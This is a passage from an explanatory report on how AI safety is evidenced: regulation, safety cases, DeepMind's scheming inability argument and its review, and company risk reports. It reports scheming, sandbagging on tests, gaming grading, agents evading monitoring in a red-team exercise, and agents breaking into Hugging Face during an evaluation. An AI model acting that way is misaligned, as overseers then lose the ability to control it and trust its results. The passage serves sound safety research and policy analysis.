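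This approach works well for a network with one task and a known group of patients. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single outcome to measure. A capable model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave better as a result, a problem that medicine rarely has to consider.

### A standard for formal robustness checks

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers proving properties of neural networks. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing robustness. The properties include stability (whether the output stays the same, or nearly the same, across a set of inputs) and reachability (whether a system that uses the network can enter a particular set of states). The standard also explains which methods suit which networks and how to use them from design to operation. It does not specify how robust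 a given product has to be.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not prescribe formal methods. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. ISO standards are voluntary, and following one creates no such presumption unless the EU adopts and lists it.

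The harmonised standards for AI have taken longer than planned, which is partly why the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements originally due in August 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written. This openness matters because a seemingly technical choice, such as between a proof and a sampled test, determines what companies have to show.

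### Laws for the most capable models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

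A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the code must decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework. It must usually bring in independent evaluators. After a serious incident, it must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

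The code's list of possible safety measures includes techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is the closest the code comes to formal proof. Developers may choose other measures from the list, such as filtering the model's outputs or training it to refuse requests.

Some of the required evidence is about the company rather than the model. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, examines the code's commitment on who manages risk. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people they assign enough staff, money, information and computing power. Meeting these requirements doesn't show that a model is safe, but a company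 that fails to meet them is less likely to discover that its model is dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

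New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

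An audit can establish that a company ran the evaluations it promised, but this does not make a weak evaluation more informative. If a search would find a dangerous disposition only 22 per cent of the time, as the average tool did on the hardest *AuditBench* models, its detection rate stays the same after an auditor confirms that the search took place.

### Why the evidence differs

| Product | Main evidence | Consequence of not having it | Role of formal proof |
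|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional aircraft software | Code traced to requirements, with tests | No approval | Can replace some tests |
| Aircraft networks (proposed rules) | Data and performance across stated conditions | No approval | One possible method |
| Drugs | Controlled trials | No approval | None |
| AI medical devices | A trial, or comparison with an existing device | No authorisation | None |
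| Frontier models in the EU | Evaluations and the developer's risk assessment | Fines or restrictions on sale | One possible safety measure |
| Frontier models in US states | Published frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Fines | None |

Within aviation and medicine, regulators require more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls this proportionality a cornerstone of its approach. Requirements do not follow the same pattern across sectors. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Yet a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, while a company selling software that screens for eye disease needs permission first.

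The maturity of the methods better explains what evidence regulators accept. Authorities accept proofs about aircraft software because engineers know how to produce and check them, and nobody demands a proof about a drug because nobody could supply one. But a lack of good methods can lead to opposite policies. EASA responded by keeping neural networks out of the most critical software, while lawmakers facing a similar lack for frontier models let developers release them and report what they had done.

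The best explanation for what the American state laws require seems to be that companies could already produce it. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks and test results before any law required them, so the laws mainly made existing practice compulsory and easier to check. The EU goes further and requires developers to reduce risks, but under the code they still write their own criteria for an acceptable risk.

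Disasters also helped bring about the rules for drugs, and frontier AI has had no comparable disaster. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that their drugs were safe, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs worked.

### The case for asking for more

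Regulators who ask only for evidence that companies already have give them little reason to develop anything better. After the 1962 law, the FDA reviewed drugs that it had approved on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had completed most of the review and found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Their makers had sold them for years without running the trials that would have shown this. A requirement can also come with help in meeting it. When DO-333 was new, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write three worked examples of how to use it, as NASA's *DO 333 case studies* describes.

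The main argument against stronger requirements is that AI developers have no established method to adopt. Drug companies in 1962 could use controlled trials, which already existed, but nobody can yet prove that a chatbot is honest. A law that required such a proof would ban the product or, perhaps worse, encourage companies to prove something easier, such as that tiny changes to a prompt's internal representation do not alter the answer. They could then satisfy a badly written rule without making the chatbot's answers more accurate.

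Delay can also harm people. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until somebody proves them safe would lead to more injuries. Detailed rules can also become outdated. EASA's framework has taken years and is still unfinished, and the models have changed greatly in that time.

These objections are strong against requiring a proof about a whole model, but much weaker where engineers can already write the specification. Regulators could ask for proofs about the software that stops an agent from sending an unapproved email or keeps customers' data separate. EASA's conference paper usefully suggests that an AI tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. This would cover an AI system that writes proofs for a trusted checker, but not one that gives safety advice directly to an engineer.

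As evidence about the model itself, regulators could ask for a measured detection rate. A developer that reports finding no dangerous disposition would also have to report how often the same search found one in models deliberately trained to have it. Results for planted dispositions may overstate how well the search works, but a developer whose search missed most of them could no longer present finding nothing as strong evidence of safety.

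## What AI companies offer as evidence

Companies that build frontier models publish most of their safety results in system cards and risk reports. Some have also begun to write safety cases, because a list of test results does not explain why a model is safe enough to use.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The author divides this claim into smaller ones, explains why they are enough to establish it, and supports each with evidence. A careful author also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

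Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' emails, and claims that fewer than 1 email in 1,000 will mislead a customer. It argues that no email goes out without an employee's approval, and that employees reject nearly all misleading drafts. Engineers can prove the first point, as in the earlier email example, but the second needs an experiment. The company mixes 200 misleading drafts into the employees' usual work, and they reject 190, missing 5 per cent. If 1 draft in 100 is misleading and employees miss 5 per cent of those, about 1 email in 2,000 will mislead a customer, so the claim holds. A defeater might be that the employees knew about the experiment and took unusual care. If they normally miss 20 per cent, the figure is 1 in 500 and the claim is false.

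Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and sorted the evidence into seven kinds: tests, comparisons with other systems or people, calculated risk models, expert judgement, formal methods, records from real use, and mechanistic evidence such as interpretability. By their classification, about 40 studies explicitly used tests or other observed behaviour, about 14 used formal methods and six used mechanistic evidence. They consider formal methods most useful for claims about limits on a system, such as which tools it can use. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

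Arguments that a model is safe take three main forms: it could not cause serious harm even if it tried (inability), safeguards would stop it if it tried (control), or it would not try (alignment).

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published an early inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). It concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside Google even if it had such a goal, and did not try to show that it had none.

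The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also needs basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise is true if the model lacks either ability, so a mistake about one of them would not make it false.

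Five stealth tests measured how well a model could reason about oversight and get round it. Another eleven tests measured situational awareness, largely by checking whether the model would notice and remove a restriction in its own software environment. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two tests in each group. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a model that fails such tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

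This approach is attractive because nobody has to determine the model's goals. But the tests only work if the model performs as well as it can, and a scheming model might fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag, the model would need enough situational awareness to recognise that it was being tested and that a low score would serve its goal. A low score could therefore come from a model with very little situational awareness or a great deal of it.

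### What outside reviewers found

Six people spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise the company for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but they also report serious gaps.

The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities being tested than if it had them. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do what the tests required, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. In real use, a model may have tools, a long memory and accumulated context that it did not have in the tests.

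The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported that premise by claiming that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' main counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

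Both events were accidents, so they do not show that a schemer could succeed without stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. But CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample to DeepMind's claim about people. If one careless change can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate one might too, and the model would not have to stay hidden afterwards.

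DeepMind did not define severe harm or say whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the argument to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding for an exploratory paper.

### What happened as models improved

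An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability no longer holds once the model gains that ability. DeepMind limited its argument to immediate successors released within four months. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of the missing abilities, because an agent that understands its own situation is more useful.

In late 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro almost always solved three situational-awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, while its stealth was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The argument therefore depended more on the stealth tests, but the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of the five tests the comparison between model and humans gave the opposite result.

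Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers much more than what the model is unable to do. Its chapter on loss of control still includes capability thresholds, but adds an overall risk assessment, a list of key assumptions and an assessment of the model's alignment. Another part covers monitoring and preventing harmful actions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

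A test that gives a model an incentive and an opportunity to sabotage something measures whether it does so. Switching to such tests is sensible for a model that might be capable of scheming, but it brings back the problem of showing that a model lacks a dangerous disposition, which DeepMind's original argument avoided.

### The RobotCorp trial

A company that builds a component into a larger product can often reuse the supplier's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attempt to do this with DeepMind's argument. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software.

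The argument did not fit RobotCorp's needs.

| | DeepMind's argument | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model works | Inside Google | RobotCorp's product development |
| Harm | Severe harm, which the reviewers took to include losses above $1 billion | Any death, more than one casualty, or losses above $10 million |
| Oversight | Google's | RobotCorp's own |
| Period | Four months, including immediate successors | Three months, with new checks after each update |

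The most serious mismatch was in oversight. DeepMind thought a model would need great stealth because people at Google would catch a clumsy one. Customers use the model without that oversight, so Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument.

The team recorded 18 defeaters, 11 of them about the inability argument. By the end, only one no longer applied, because the team had dropped the assumption that overseeing an AI system works as well as overseeing a person.

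They then designed a different safety case, which mainly claimed that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allowed half of that risk for human malice, a quarter for mistakes and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, for scheming. To stay within the limit for scheming, they relied on physical limits that the robot's software could not override and on several checks of the agent's code. One check blocks any code that does not match an approved requirement. Another looks for sabotage that the agent has spread across several changes. Two engineers also review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.

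Proof would suit some of these safeguards. Engineers could prove that the program guarding the codebase never accepts a change without a matching approval, whatever the agent writes. Experiments with planted faults could test whether reviewers notice well-hidden sabotage. If code review alone had to keep the miss rate below 1 in 40,000, the 3/n bound would require reviewers to catch about 120,000 planted faults without a miss. If the robot's physical limits are independent of the code, such a test is unnecessary.

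None of the evidence for the new safeguards exists yet, and nobody justified the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team therefore changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more work on the safeguards. They also compared their case with guidance on human insiders and found risks they had missed, such as the agent influencing employees or helping a malicious one.

The trial used an imaginary company and shared two authors with the earlier review, so it does not independently confirm that review's findings. But the mismatch between Google's oversight and a customer's would affect any real buyer. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases for their models as components, stating the conditions of safe use and the known ways the model can fail. Suppliers in the railway and car industries already provide such documents. Barrett and colleagues know of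 no developer that offers an alignment argument its customers could use in any setting.

### What the companies' reports rely on

The reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI combine similar kinds of evidence but emphasise different ones.

Google describes its safety framework as capability-focused. Its reports compare each model with critical capability levels, the thresholds at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The Argon report does this for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and includes testing by outside organisations. A capability test is most informative when the model fails despite serious attempts to help it succeed. Once a model passes, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards, so the Argon report also includes tests of how well Google's misuse filters withstand attack.

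Anthropic gives more weight to how its models behave. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, alongside tests of misuse, computer use and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored). Later that year, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage. The company was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

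The pilot report combined an alignment argument with an inability argument, so that a mistake in one would not necessarily invalidate the whole case. It also listed conditions under which its conclusion would extend to later models, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. A proof about Opus 4's weights would not extend to later models in this way. Extending the conclusion is useful for a company that releases models every few months, but it assumes that the conditions cover every change that could affect the conclusion.

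Anthropic also uses interpretability in these arguments more than the other two companies do, for example to check whether recognising a test affected a model's behaviour. Such checks help interpret the behavioural tests, but they do not fully explain the model's goals.

OpenAI's most detailed recent evidence concerns monitoring. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable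 as GPT-6 Astra.

This kind of outside test is much more useful than a statement that monitoring exists, because it gives the company specific gaps to close. But it does not show how often a capable model would find gaps that two people missed in three weeks.

None of the three companies bases a claim about the model itself on formal proof. They have more scope to use proof for containment, such as for the software that limits which machines an agent can contact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Barrett and colleagues take the agents' stealth and situational awareness as a sign that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. They also think the incident was more a failure of security engineering than a new kind of problem.

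### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

An alignment argument would be much stronger if researchers could read a model's goals directly from its weights and activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to work towards this kind of detailed understanding. In late 2025 it announced a move to what Nanda calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a specific safety problem, tries simple methods first and measures whether they help.

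One reason was disappointing results from more ambitious methods, especially sparse autoencoders. The team had tried using the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold, did better, including on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Another reason was that current models already show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests, so researchers can check their methods on real problems instead of hoping that a general understanding will eventually be useful.

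Treating a probe as a test makes interpretability easier to use in a safety case. A probe for harmful requests has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and a reviewer can measure both without accepting any theory of how the model works. But the probe then has the usual weaknesses of a test, and nobody has a reliable collection of models that really scheme on which to test a probe for scheming.

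The team's decision means that a company should not rely on having a detailed understanding in time for its next release. It is not evidence that such an understanding is impossible, and researchers elsewhere are still pursuing one.

### When companies judge the evidence too weak

Some of the people with the closest access to the evidence do not find it convincing. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

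Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. DeepMind wrote a safety case for internal use for the same reason, since a model inside an AI company may have access to the company's code, its research and the systems that monitor the model.

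Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

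The test for ending the pause on releases is fairly clear, because outside experts can attack the filters and count how often they succeed, though Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough. Enough progress on alignment is harder to define. The 14-day wait gives Anthropic some time to examine a new model before relying on it internally, but the outside review of DeepMind's argument took three months.

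The six-week delay may not make much difference to the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay could still make Anthropic's next model much safer if the company uses the time to find and fix a serious flaw.
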